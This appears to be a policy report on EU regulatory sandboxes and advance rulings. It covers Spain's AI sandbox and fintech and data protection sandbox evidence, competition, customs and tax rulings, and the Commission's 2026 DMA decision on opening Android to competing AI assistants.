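On 4 December 2026 the Council, which represents member state governments, announced a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. Under the recommendation, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), governments should set clear conditions for admission, liability, confidentiality and the move to market after testing. They should also have procedures for stopping harmful experiments, keep paperwork low and make it easier to run sandboxes across borders.

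The recommendation is not binding and leaves Article 57 unchanged. According to Europalov, a Norwegian information service on EU law, the Commission proposed it as a framework for areas where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes. Unlike the AI Act, it allows temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. A government can use such an exemption to relax national rules, but a recommendation does not allow it to waive an EU regulation.

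Some AI products could benefit from both an AI sandbox and a national sandbox that lifts other rules. For example, a company might want to test a delivery robot on pavements where national traffic law bans motorised vehicles. The national sandbox could lift the ban on certain streets for six months, and the AI sandbox could help the company work out which parts of the AI Act apply to the robot. Article 57(4) requires the authorities in charge of different sandboxes to cooperate. The company would still need a separate legal basis for each part of the test.

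In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. If several national experiments show that a rule serves no purpose, governments have evidence for repealing it. Participants in AI sandboxes can produce similar evidence about the AI Act, but only EU legislators can act on most of it.

### Choosing a country

The European Commission's draft lets a firm apply to a sandbox in a country where it is not based. Marcelin warns that providers might choose the least strict sandbox, which is known as forum shopping. Suppose one authority accepts error rates of up to 10% and another only up to 5%. A firm that expects to reach 8% will prefer the first. If its exit report has the same legal effects everywhere, the more lenient country has in practice set the requirement for the whole EU.

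Other authorities must view the report favourably but do not have to agree with it, which is a partial safeguard against leniency. They will soon give little weight to reports from an authority known to be lenient. But this also leaves honest firms less protected, because they cannot know whether an authority abroad will accept a careful report. The draft's recitals mention mutual recognition, but none of its ten articles explains how one country should treat another's report.

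More detailed reports would ease the problem. If a report states which data the firm used, how it measured errors and its results for each group, a second authority can check the first authority's reasoning instead of having to trust it. The Act already requires exit reports to include results, and the AI Board could specify these details in its templates. Firms also have good reasons to go abroad, such as an authority's expertise in medical AI or the lack of any sandbox at home.

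### Unequal access and what regulators learn

National authorities vary widely in their experience with sandboxes. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* notes that France and Sweden have worked with data protection sandboxes, while other member states have never designed or joined one. Even experienced authorities can help only a few firms at a time. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. If all 27 member states took 12 a year, there would be 324 places, enough for about 6% of providers if 5,000 wanted one. The rest would compete with firms that had received months of free official advice.

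The best answer to this objection is to publish the exit reports, so that a sandbox also helps firms that never took part. If each of the 324 reports answered a question for 20 other firms, almost 6,500 firms would benefit. But a participant can veto publication of its report, and it has little reason to give competitors the answers for free. Authorities could make vetoes less common by preferring applicants who agree to publish. The draft arguably allows this, since the selection criteria include how widely others can use the lessons.

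Regulators can also use what they learn from sandboxes in guidelines and inspections, and national authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports or summaries of them. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) argues that this constant experimentation makes the AI Act less stable. A firm that follows advice from 2027 could find in 2029 that the authority has changed its mind after seeing other products. However, a term like "appropriate" is uncertain even without sandboxes, and examining cases in detail should help authorities make it more precise. They could limit the disruption by applying a new interpretation only to products launched or substantially changed after they publish it.

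The lessons an authority draws from its sandbox may also be one-sided, because careful firms are more likely to volunteer than careless ones. An authority that relies on them could underestimate how badly some products perform. Officials who work with a developer for months may also become too sympathetic to it. An authority can guard against this by using different staff for sandbox projects and inspections, but the firm can then be less sure that an inspector will agree with the official who advised it.

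## What regulatory sandboxes have achieved

Spain was the first EU country to take firms through an AI sandbox from start to finish. Its programme ended in June 2026, before the duties for high-risk systems applied, so most of the evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from finance and data protection.

| Sandbox | Participants | Exemptions from the law |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's AI sandbox, 2025–2026 | 12 high-risk systems, of which 11 finished | No |
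| EU pilot for securities on distributed ledgers, since 2023 | At least 7 authorised by October 2026 | Yes |
| European Blockchain Sandbox, 2023–2026 | 20 projects a year | No |
| France's data protection sandbox, since 2021 | 12 projects in the first round | No |
| Norway's data protection sandbox, since 2021 | 4 projects in the first round | No |
| UK financial sandbox, since 2016 | 118 firms in the first five rounds | Sometimes |

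### Spain's AI sandbox

The legal basis for Spain's sandbox is Royal Decree 817/2023, which the government adopted in November 2023, nine months before the AI Act entered into force. The decree creates a controlled environment where firms get guidance on the Act's high-risk rules, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker Spain*. Firms could apply from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, according to the ministry's announcement, *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call* (2024). Over 300 people attended the information session, according to LUMSA's *Spain*.

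The ministry received 44 applications and chose 12 systems. The programme began in April 2025 (AESIA, 2025) and had three phases. Participants first got training and advice on their duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the Act. The ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) records that 11 systems had finished by the closing event on 12 June 2026, but does not explain why the twelfth had not.

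Participants mainly got free advice. They gained little legal certainty, because the sandbox closed seven weeks before most of the AI Act's remaining rules, including those on sandboxes, began to apply. They therefore probably cannot require an inspector to take their results "positively into account" under Article 57. The ministry also gave them diplomas, which may impress customers but have no defined legal effect.

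Firms outside the sandbox gained more than usual because Spain turned the lessons into 16 public guides. Mondaq's *New AESIA guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act* explains that two are introductory and thirteen cover specific requirements for high-risk systems. The last group is for self-assessment, according to ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025). AESIA published the guides in December 2025, before the Commission had cited any harmonised standards. The recruitment-software firm can use them to plan its tests even if it has never dealt with a Spanish authority. But the guides are not binding, and following them does not create a presumption of conformity.

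The ministry did not state the programme's cost in its closing announcement. If ten officials and advisers worked on it for the full fourteen months at €70,000 a year each, it would have cost about €820,000, or €74,000 for each system that finished, which is a lot for advice to one firm. But if 2,000 other firms each saved €500 in legal fees by reading the guides, those savings alone would exceed the cost of the programme.

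There is almost no evidence on whether the systems improved. María González Veracruz, the secretary of state responsible for AI, said at the closing event that the sandbox showed it was possible to innovate and regulate at the same time. The announcement includes no test results or quotes from participants.

Spain plans more sandboxes. A bill that the government approved in May 2026 would let other market surveillance authorities run them in their own sectors, with the bodies that protect fundamental rights taking part.

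### The EU pilot for securities on distributed ledgers

Since March 2023 the EU's pilot regime for distributed ledgers has allowed national regulators to exempt platforms that use them from a fixed list of provisions, if the platforms protect investors in other ways. A distributed ledger is a record that several computers keep jointly, and firms can use one to issue and trade shares and bonds as digital tokens. EU securities law was written for a market with central depositories, brokers and securities accounts, so a platform that does everything on one ledger would break several of its rules. Under its exemption, the German platform 21X may let private investors trade directly instead of through a broker, but it has to assess their knowledge first.

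Few firms have joined. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2024) told the EU institutions after the first year that no platform had yet been authorised. National regulators had approved three by May 2025, and ESMA's *Authorised DLT Market Infrastructures* (2026) lists six as of January 2026. The exchange group Boerse Stuttgart got a licence in October, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Boerse Stuttgart Group receives DLT TSS licence*.

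The platforms also did little business. ESMA (2025) found that by the end of May 2025 the Czech securities depository, CSD Prague, had recorded six share issues worth €11.9 million in total and one debt issue worth €401. 21X had recorded one debt issue of up to $500 million. The third platform, 360X, had not opened.

ESMA gave several reasons for the low uptake:

- **Payment.** The platforms cannot settle trades in central bank money, the safest means of payment, so they use commercial bank money or electronic tokens. This adds risk for large investors.
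- **Isolation.** They have no live connections to the existing depositories and payment systems.
- **Size limits.** Only shares of companies worth less than €500 million and bond issues below €1 billion qualify, and each platform has an overall limit of €6 billion.
- **Cost.** Newcomers must pay for technology, cybersecurity, risk management and legal work before they earn anything.
- **Doubt about the future.** Larger firms may not want to invest in a regime that could end.

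Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that the pilot excludes structured products, such as notes whose value depends on another asset, although most tokenised products on the market are of this kind. The law firm also reports that the six-year limit on each permission kept some firms away. An exemption is of little use to a firm if it doesn't cover the products the firm wants to sell or expires before the firm has recovered its costs.

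Joining also takes a long time. German and European authorities scrutinised 21X for a year and a half, according to Bird & Bird's *Financial regulators issue first license for a blockchain-based trading and settlement system*. The company then received a written permission that names each rule it does not have to follow, which no AI sandbox offers. ESMA publishes these exemptions, so competitors can see what regulators have accepted before applying.

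360X paused its application because it could not find a settlement service that both used a distributed ledger and complied with EU law. It resumed the application in December 2024 with a service from Clearstream, an established depository, and in the end asked for no exemptions.

The pilot probably helped regulators learn more than it helped firms make money. ESMA recommended higher limits, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed removing the limits on individual products and the time limit on permissions, and raising the overall limit to €100 billion. Regulators could also grant exemptions that are not on the current list, which would help with legal obstacles that nobody predicted.

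But participants have to wait for the benefit. Taylor Wessing expects a political agreement by the end of 2027, almost five years after the pilot began. *Call for Action from DLT operators and applicants* (Jurgilas, Heinzle and colleagues, 2026) warned that the pilot could become a "success trap", a good experiment cut short by slow legislation, and asked for a quick fix. In September, *EU lawmakers consider broader access to DLT regime with stronger ESMA role* (Roux, 2026) reported that Parliament's lead negotiator had drafted a compromise that would admit more kinds of firms. AI sandboxes could have the same problem, because participants may have left the market by the time legislators amend an unworkable article of the AI Act.

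### The European Blockchain Sandbox

The Commission-funded European Blockchain Sandbox was closer to a series of meetings than to a test. It brought each project together with the regulators whose rules might apply, often from several countries. Its *Best practices report* (2025) states that the sandbox supported 20 projects a year, approved none of them and could not exempt anyone from the law. The third and final group met in late 2025, according to Iberian Lawyer's *Bird & Bird advises on European Blockchain Sandbox report*.

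For a small firm, the main benefit was free access to a group of officials it could not easily have brought together itself. According to Conventus Law, more than 50 authorities contributed to the first round, which is more than two per project. The drawback is that several authorities have to prepare for a single firm. An AI product that uses health data and falls under medical device law would need a similar group.

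The organisers published a report on the lessons of each round so that outsiders could benefit too. However, European Blockchain Sandbox (2025) explains that a point was left out of the report if any participant, whether a firm or a regulator, had reservations about it. For example, if regulators from two countries disagreed about who is responsible for personal data on a blockchain, either could keep that disagreement out of the report, even though it is what other firms would most want to know about. The published lessons are therefore likely to be reliable where they are clear, but to leave out many of the hardest questions.

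An AI sandbox could avoid this by letting participants remove trade secrets, but not legal conclusions, from the report. Where authorities disagree, the report could set out both positions without naming the firm.

### Data protection sandboxes in France and Norway

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, opened a sandbox in 2021. It chose 12 digital health projects for the first round, giving intensive support to four and lighter support to eight. Later rounds covered education and AI in public services. The CNIL advises participants on complying with the GDPR but does not suspend any of the regulation's rules.

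One of the first projects came from Lille University Hospital, which wanted to train models together with other hospitals without moving patient records. In this method, called federated learning, each hospital trains the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The legal question was how the GDPR applies if no record leaves its hospital. Keeping records local lowers the risk to patients, but each hospital still processes personal data when it trains the model, so it needs a legal ground and must protect the records. The shared changes also count as personal data if someone could use them to recover information about a patient.

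Norway applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, chose four projects from 25 applications for the first round of its regulatory sandbox in 2021. One came from NAV, the national welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would stay off work so that its staff could invite only those who needed help to a meeting.

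Datatilsynet and NAV concluded that the agency had a legal basis for using such predictions to support its staff's decisions. They were much less sure that it had one for training the model, because NAV would have to use the records of many people who had long since returned to work and would get nothing from it. NAV got this unwelcome but specific answer before putting the system into use. The answer also showed the legislature that the law would need to allow such training more clearly if it wanted agencies to develop these tools.

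Datatilsynet publishes a full report on each project, including the legal reasoning. The same distinction between using a model and training one applies to other public bodies with old case files, so they can use the report without applying for a sandbox place. Private firms can use less of it, because they usually rely on different legal grounds. The recruitment-software firm could still learn from it that permission to rank this year's applicants does not automatically cover training a model on data from last year's.

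Participants in both countries mostly gained advice and a better understanding of the law. They also gained some legal certainty because the authority advising them also enforces the GDPR, though neither authority promised immunity. The cost per project depends mainly on staff time, and specialised projects can take lawyers and engineers months. Norway's authority publishes its reasoning, which probably gives outsiders the most benefit for that money.

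### The UK financial sandbox and investment

The best measurements come from the UK, where the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) designed the first financial sandbox. The UK was still in the EU at the time, but the sandbox was a national scheme, separate from any EU sandbox law. Firms test a product on a limited number of customers for about six months, with a case officer to guide them. Many need the FCA's authorisation to operate, and the sandbox also helps them get it. AI sandboxes have no equivalent benefit, because most AI products do not need a licence.

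*Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the first five rounds of the FCA's sandbox, for which 375 firms applied and 118 were accepted. Its main sample has 56 firms and covers 2014 to mid-2019. Because firms entered at different times, the study could compare how much money firms raised after entering with how much later entrants raised in the same period. If entry helps, the first group should raise more.

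Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, an estimated $700,000 for an average deal. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points from an average of 6.1%, an increase of about half. The effect was largest in the first year and had faded after about two years. A comparison with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the same results.

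The increase in the chance of raising capital is easier to interpret than the 15% increase in capital raised. If firms raised money 50% more often and deals stayed the same size, total capital should also rise by about 50%. The lower figure comes from measuring capital as the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. Firms raised nothing in most quarters, and with so many zeros the result depends on the unit. Going from zero to $1 million counts as 0.7 when measured in millions of dollars and 13.8 when measured in dollars. The researchers still found an increase using several other methods, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

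Cornelli and colleagues' findings also suggest that sandbox firms benefited from both greater investor confidence and free advice. Young and small firms gained most, and firms raised more from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained only about half as much as the rest, presumably because they needed a case officer's advice less.

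Participants also survived more often, with about 75% still operating by early 2022, compared with 60% of similar firms. With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The comparison also favours the sandbox if some of the similar firms had closed before its participants entered, since only operating firms can enter. Participants became more likely to obtain a patent too, though patents were rare in both groups. Neither survival nor patents show whether customers got better or safer products.

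### Selection, publicity and small samples

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) studied the same five rounds and reached a less favourable conclusion about participants. It paired each young firm in the sandbox with a randomly chosen high-growth firm from the same industry and founding year, and compared the two before and after the sandbox firm entered.

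| | Paired firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which a firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Average number of employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

Sandbox firms were larger and raised money more often than other firms, but this was already true before they entered. The changes after entry were too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers concluded that the sandbox was better at selecting strong companies than at improving the ones it admitted.

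The two studies used different data and controlled for firms' characteristics differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Timing may also explain some of it. As Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge, a firm could put off raising money until the FCA had accepted it into the sandbox. Funding would then jump after entry even if the total over several years stayed the same, and the effect would fade, as it does in their data.

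The effect of publicity is hard to separate from the effect of the sandbox's help. The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, and investors may treat acceptance as a mark of quality. If they then move money from an equally good firm that the FCA rejected, the participant gains without any benefit to the economy. The $700,000 of investment also doesn't measure the benefit, because investors get a share of the company in return.

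Both studies also rest on few events. The 56 firms raised money in 6.1% of their 908 combined quarters, or about 55 quarters. Hellmann and colleagues compared fundraising across only 38 pairs, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their result is good evidence that participants were stronger to begin with, but weak evidence that the sandbox does not help them.

They found better results for firms outside the sandbox. Two to three quarters after a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after a year more of them raised money. One explanation is that later firms copied what the regulator had already accepted. For example, the FCA had agreed with an early crowdfunding platform that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, so later platforms could expect it to accept the same method. But the result was statistically significant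 only in some quarters, and a growing industry may attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups.

A better study would compare firms that barely got into a sandbox with firms that barely missed. The FCA does not publish the names of rejected applicants, so outside researchers cannot make this comparison. Authorities that run AI sandboxes could keep the scores of all applicants and give researchers confidential access to them. When several applicants are equally suitable, an authority could also draw lots, which would make the comparison fair because only chance would decide which of them got in.

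Even if a country admitted firms to its sandbox by lot, it would have too few firms to show whether the sandbox reduced faults. Suppose Spain had found 24 equally suitable applicants and admitted 12 by lot, and inspectors later found serious faults in 3 of the 12 participants' systems and 6 of the other 12. The sandbox would seem to have halved the number of faulty systems, but if it had no effect, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 40% of the time. If all 27 member states did the same and got the same proportions, 81 of 324 participants' systems would be faulty, compared with 162 of the 324 others, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The countries would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a serious fault and inspect both groups in the same way.

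## Advance rulings in EU competition, customs, tax and digital-markets law

A firm leaves an AI sandbox with a report that other authorities must consider but may disagree with. Some other EU laws let a firm get a decision on its plans before it acts. The EU has issued such decisions since the 1960s. How well they worked depended largely on how many firms asked for one, how soon the authority had to answer, and which other authorities had to accept the answer.

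### Competition: notification under Regulation 17

EU competition law prohibits companies from making agreements that restrict competition, unless the agreements bring enough benefits. Under Regulation 17, adopted in 1962, a company could notify an agreement to the Commission and ask for a negative clearance or an exemption. A negative clearance meant that the prohibition did not apply, while an exemption meant that the agreement did restrict competition but its benefits justified it. Only the Commission could grant an exemption.

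Notification also protected the parties from fines for carrying out the agreement, unless the Commission warned them that it saw no case for an exemption. This protection began on notification, whereas Givati's US taxpayers gain nothing until they receive a ruling. Companies therefore notified almost any agreement that might be doubtful. By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, according to its 1999 white paper. At 30 formal decisions a year, clearing them would have taken more than 1,200 years.

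The Commission dealt with much of the backlog through a general rule. Thousands of the notified agreements were similar contracts between a manufacturer and an exclusive distributor, so in 1967 the Commission exempted the whole category in a single regulation, known as a block exemption. This saved work, as Kaplow's analysis predicts when many firms face the same question.

For most other agreements, the Commission came to rely on comfort letters, in which officials said they saw no reason to act and were closing the file. By the 1990s it was closing more than nine in ten notified cases informally. The letters took less work than formal decisions but gave companies much weaker protection. In 1980 the Court of Justice held, in a group of cases about perfume distribution, that comfort letters did not bind national courts. These courts could apply the prohibition but not grant an exemption,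 so a company with a favourable letter could still lose its contract in court.

The notification system did little to uncover serious breaches. In 35 years, the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements that nobody had complained about. Companies that secretly fixed prices did not notify their agreements, and reviewing harmless contracts left officials less time to look for price-fixing.

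Regulation 1/2003 abolished notification from 1 May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements, and national authorities and courts play a larger part in enforcement, according to the law firm Steptoe. The official reasoning is that businesses are generally well placed to judge whether their own conduct is legal, according to Industrial News' *European Commission issues guidance on joint purchasing and technical specifications*. By 2004 companies could also consult four decades of decisions and judgments, whereas developers under the AI Act have no such record.

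The Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024, or about eleven a year, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024). Ending notification probably helped by freeing staff, but we can't tell how much from the count alone, because the Commission was also offering lower fines to cartel members who confessed.

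### The few guidance letters since 2004

The 2004 reform kept two ways of getting an answer from the Commission. The Commission can formally decide that the prohibition does not apply to an agreement, but it has never done so. It can also send an informal guidance letter on a new question, but it sent none for sixteen years, until the pandemic, when it advised medicine makers on how to cooperate to prevent shortages.

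In 2022 the Commission relaxed the conditions for seeking informal guidance. Companies could then ask about "novel or unresolved questions", according to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector* (2025). The Commission took nearly three years to issue the first two letters under the new conditions, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). It issued both on 9 July 2025.

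The port operator APM Terminals had asked for one of the letters. It wanted to work with other operators to buy electric vehicles for moving containers and agree on technical specifications. Diesel vehicles were much cheaper, and equipment from different suppliers did not always work together, so a single operator had little reason to switch. CDE Almería reproduces the Commission's explanation that the agreement could speed up the switch to electric vehicles and reduce emissions. The other letter concerned a group of car companies that wanted to negotiate patent licences together.

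These are good uses of individual guidance, because the arrangements were unusual and the companies could describe them before spending much money. However, a guidance letter does not bind courts, and the Commission can re-examine the agreement if the facts change. The Commission has issued few letters, partly because block exemptions and guidelines now cover most ordinary agreements, so other companies have few published examples.

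### Mergers: an answer within a deadline

The Commission's merger control also relies on notification but works much better. Companies must notify any merger above certain turnover thresholds and normally cannot complete it until the Commission approves. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions. If it has serious doubts, it opens an in-depth investigation, which normally takes another 90 working days and can take up to 125. If the Commission misses the deadline, the merger is automatically approved.

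The Commission's statistics show how rarely it refuses:

| Year | Mergers notified | Mergers prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 382 | 3 |
| 2020 | 361 | 0 |
| 2021 | 405 | 0 |
| 2022 | 371 | 2 |
| 2023 | 356 | 1 |

The Commission prohibited 6 of 1,875 mergers in these five years, about one in 300. This figure understates its influence, because companies also withdrew some plans, changed others to win approval and probably never attempted the most harmful ones. The official deadlines also understate the wait, because they start to run only when the notification is complete. In difficult cases, companies and officials may exchange drafts for months beforehand.

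Approval gives the companies strong protection. National competition authorities cannot block the same merger under their own competition laws, and the Commission can withdraw its approval only on limited grounds, such as false information or a broken commitment. It can also punish false information without undoing the merger. In 2017 it fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it about whether Facebook could match its users' accounts with those of WhatsApp, but left its approval of Facebook's 2014 purchase of WhatsApp in place.

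The thresholds keep the number of cases manageable, and most notifications qualify for a simplified procedure. A merger is also a single event with a clear date. The Commission has to predict its effects, but it doesn't have to approve every product the merged company later sells. An authority approving AI products would have neither advantage unless the law limited which products needed approval and how long each approval covered later updates.

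### Customs: one ruling for the whole EU

The duty on an imported product depends on its code in the EU's tariff, and some products could fit several codes. Before importing, a company can ask a national customs authority for binding tariff information, a decision that gives the correct code for a particular product.

The authority must normally decide within 120 days of accepting the application. It charges no fee, though the applicant may have to pay for laboratory tests. The decision binds customs authorities in every member state for three years. Since 2016 it has also bound the company that requested it, even if it is unfavourable. National authorities issue tens of thousands of these decisions a year, and Germany has long issued the largest share. The Commission publishes them, without confidential details, in a database.

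A ruling protects only its holder, and only for goods that match the description. It lapses early if legislators change the relevant part of the tariff, and in *Timmermans Transport* (2004) the Court of Justice accepted that an authority may revoke a ruling when it changes its interpretation of a code. The holder can sometimes keep using the old ruling for up to six months to complete contracts it has already signed, which limits its losses without leaving a mistaken ruling in use for long.

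Because one country's decision binds all the others, companies have a reason to apply to the most generous authority, which is called BTI shopping. Suppose a company imports €10 million worth of devices a year. One country would classify them under a code with a 4% duty, and another under a code with no duty. A ruling from the second country would save the company €1.2 million over three years, wherever in the EU it imported the devices.

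To prevent this, EU law requires a company to apply where it is based or where it will use the ruling, and bars it from applying twice for the same goods. Authorities must check the database for conflicting rulings before they decide. If they still disagree, the Commission can suspend new rulings on those goods and order countries to revoke incorrect ones. A group of companies could still apply through subsidiaries in different countries, so officials need to compare the goods as well as the applicants' names.

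Customs classification suits advance rulings because the product usually stays the same and an official can examine a sample to answer factual questions, such as whether a device contains a radio transmitter. Whether ranking software has an "appropriate" error rate is a matter of judgement, and the answer may be different for next month's version.

### Tax: when another authority rejects the ruling

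Tax authorities in many EU countries also give advance rulings. A multinational company might ask how to divide its profits between subsidiaries, which affects how much tax it pays in each country. A ruling normally protects the company from a different interpretation by the same tax authority, but the European Commission can still challenge it as illegal state aid. The EU prohibits most selective advantages that governments give to companies unless the Commission has approved them.

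Apple had two such rulings, from 1991 and 2007, in which Ireland's tax authority agreed with two Apple companies how to calculate the taxable profits of their Irish branches. In 2016 the Commission decided that the method had given Apple an illegal advantage, and ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in tax for 2003 to 2014, plus interest. Ireland stood by the rulings and, like Apple, challenged the decision in court. The EU's General Court ruled for them in 2020, but on appeal the Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in September 2024.

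The finance company of the carmaker Fiat was more successful. In 2012 Luxembourg's tax authority approved the company's method of calculating its taxable profit. The Commission decided in 2015 that the ruling was illegal aid worth €20 million to €30 million, and the General Court agreed. In November 2022, after seven years of uncertainty for Fiat, the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had compared Fiat's treatment with its own idea of normal taxation instead of with the rules in Luxembourg law.

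The national authorities could apply their own tax law, but they couldn't decide whether the result was lawful state aid. Good faith is little help to a company in this position. The Commission can order recovery without proving that the company did anything wrong, because recovery is not a fine. The Court also expects a careful company to check that the government has notified any aid to the Commission, which Ireland and Luxembourg had not done. A national AI authority that gave an assurance about training data would be similarly limited, since it could not bind the privacy regulator.

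Many tax rulings were also secret, so neither competitors nor other governments could object while the arrangement was new. Since 2017, EU tax authorities have had to exchange information about cross-border rulings. This exposes doubtful rulings sooner, when a company may owe one year of back tax rather than ten.

### Specification decisions under the DMA

Specification decisions, in which the Commission tells a gatekeeper how to meet a DMA duty, are the closest of these procedures to AI. Article 8(2) of the DMA allows them for the duties in Articles 6 and 7, and the Commission must adopt each one within six months of opening proceedings (Prighter, *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*).

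A gatekeeper can also ask for an assessment itself. Article 8(3) covers measures it "intends to implement" as well as existing ones, so Apple could have asked about its planned safeguard for Siri AI. But the gatekeeper has no right to an answer, because the Commission has discretion over whether to engage (European Commission, 2023). The Commission must treat gatekeepers equally when it decides.

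Feasey, Monti and de Streel (2026), in *The Anatomy of the DMA Process*, found that no gatekeeper had yet made such a request, although gatekeepers complained about a lack of guidance. They interviewed 21 organisations between September 2024 and February 2025, including three gatekeepers and 14 business users. (The research partly draws on work for CERRE, a think tank with funding from technology companies and regulators.) They suggest several reasons for the lack of requests:

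- Gatekeepers may expect the Commission to refuse, since it is already reluctant to give them informal guidance.
- A formal request could look like the end of friendly discussions.
- A gatekeeper may hope for a more favourable answer in private.
- Once the Commission publishes detailed requirements, it may feel obliged to act if the gatekeeper misses one.

The Commission also has reasons to be cautious about giving early guidance. It usually knows less about the product than the gatekeeper does, and a company could use the guidance against it in court even after the facts turn out to be different. Feasey and colleagues propose that gatekeepers provide evidence from trials when they ask for guidance, which would give the Commission results to assess as well as the company's promises. For example, a phone maker could test a new browser choice screen on 10,000 users and show how many found the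 alternatives.

Informal talks are faster but protect the gatekeeper less. The law firm Goodwin notes that Apple met the Commission several times and received feedback before it was fined €500 million in April 2025. The fine partly reflects ignored warnings, since Apple hadn't changed its App Store rules enough, but it also shows that talks don't protect a company from being fined.

The Commission had opened four specification proceedings by April 2026, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). It concluded two about Apple in March 2025 and two about Google in July 2026. One Apple decision deals with devices such as smartwatches, and the other with how developers ask for access to Apple's systems. The Commission would have preferred Apple to make features available without a request, but it accepted Apple's request procedure, with conditions to make it faster and more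 predictable.

### The July 2026 decision on Android and AI assistants

The Commission adopted its decision on Android on 16 July 2026. Wolters Kluwer's comparison with the April draft shows what happened to each of the thirteen features:

| Feature in the draft | What an assistant could do with it | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Home-button activation | Open on top of the current app | Kept |
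| Wake words | Start when the user speaks a phrase | Kept |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone | Kept, with certification |
| Proactive suggestions | Offer help before the user asks | Dropped |
| Context-aware intelligence | Respond continuously to what the user is doing | Kept, with certification |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera or screen | Kept |
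| Structured integration | Carry out tasks inside other apps | Kept, with certification |
| Screen automation | Operate apps by imitating the user | Kept, with certification |
| Integration with Google's services | Retrieve information from them | Kept, under a new name |
| System integration | Change the phone's settings | Kept, with certification |
| Google's models on the phone | Use them for its own tasks | Kept |
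| Other models on the phone | Install and run them | Kept |
| Background execution | Finish tasks while the user does something else | Kept |

Twelve features remain in this comparison, while the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists eleven, apparently because the Commission includes access to Gmail, Maps and other Google apps under structured integration instead of counting it separately. The dropped feature also partly remains, since the Commission gives proactive suggestions as an example of what context-aware intelligence must allow.

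For the five features that need certification, Google may require a competing assistant to meet privacy, security and integrity standards, but it may not add commercial conditions. With the user's consent, an assistant without a certificate could still listen through the microphone and see the screen, but it could not use the five features to order food or send a message through another app. A competitor therefore needs certification to offer much of what makes Gemini useful on a phone.

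The Commission set these dates:

| Date | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Publish draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Publish the final terms and begin accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Make the features available in Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 | Let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

The Commission has in effect created a system of advance approval in which Google, the applicant's largest competitor, writes the terms. Google or an independent certifier must assess each application within four weeks, so a competitor that applies on 1 May could have its answer by 29 May, nine weeks before the August deadline. But competitors will learn the final terms only three months before that deadline, and if a competitor's assistant needs major changes to qualify, Gemini will keep its lead for longer.

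### Is the Android decision too vague?

According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, the final decision moved from technical instructions towards general outcomes. In the draft, the Commission told Google to create or open an API, a defined interface between programs, so that competitors could register their wake words. In the final version, Google must let competitors register a wake word but can choose how. Anyone can test a published interface against its documentation, but to check an outcome, the Commission may need to find out whether a competitor's assistant works as well as Gemini in daily use.

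Some of the certification standards are also hard to test. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" or be "adequately hardened" against the main risks of AI agents. "Adequately" is as vague as "appropriate" in the AI Act, and Google will be the first to interpret it. If Google has consistent evidence of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm, it can temporarily suspend a certified assistant.

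The Commission took a stricter line with Apple in its 2025 decision on connected devices. It refused to let Apple choose which companies could have access, because trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify. Google will now make similar judgements about AI assistants. The most likely explanation for the difference, according to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, is that the Commission sees greater danger in software that can act on a user's behalf.

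That is a good reason for different treatment. If an attacker hijacks a pair of headphones, the damage is limited, but a hijacked assistant could read a user's messages and spend their money. Google security managers Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026) go further, arguing in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that even the final measures undermine Android's security. Google has a commercial interest in this argument, but that does not change the security risk.

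Describing outcomes also has a technical advantage. If the Commission named one interface, Google could open it to competitors and later move Gemini to a better one. Under the final decision, Google must share new functions of the listed features as soon as its own services get them, however Google builds them. Feasey and colleagues note more generally that a gatekeeper can often comply in several equally effective ways, which partly explains why the Commission hesitates to prescribe one.

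The Commission could set a measurable result and leave the method open. Suppose Gemini responds to its wake word in 98 of 100 attempts, and a competitor's assistant responds in 80 of 100 on the same phone. If the rule were that the two rates may differ by no more than three percentage points, this gap would show that something is wrong, and Google could still decide how to write the software. Both companies would have to agree on the test and on how noisy the room is, but that is easier than agreeing on what "effective" means.

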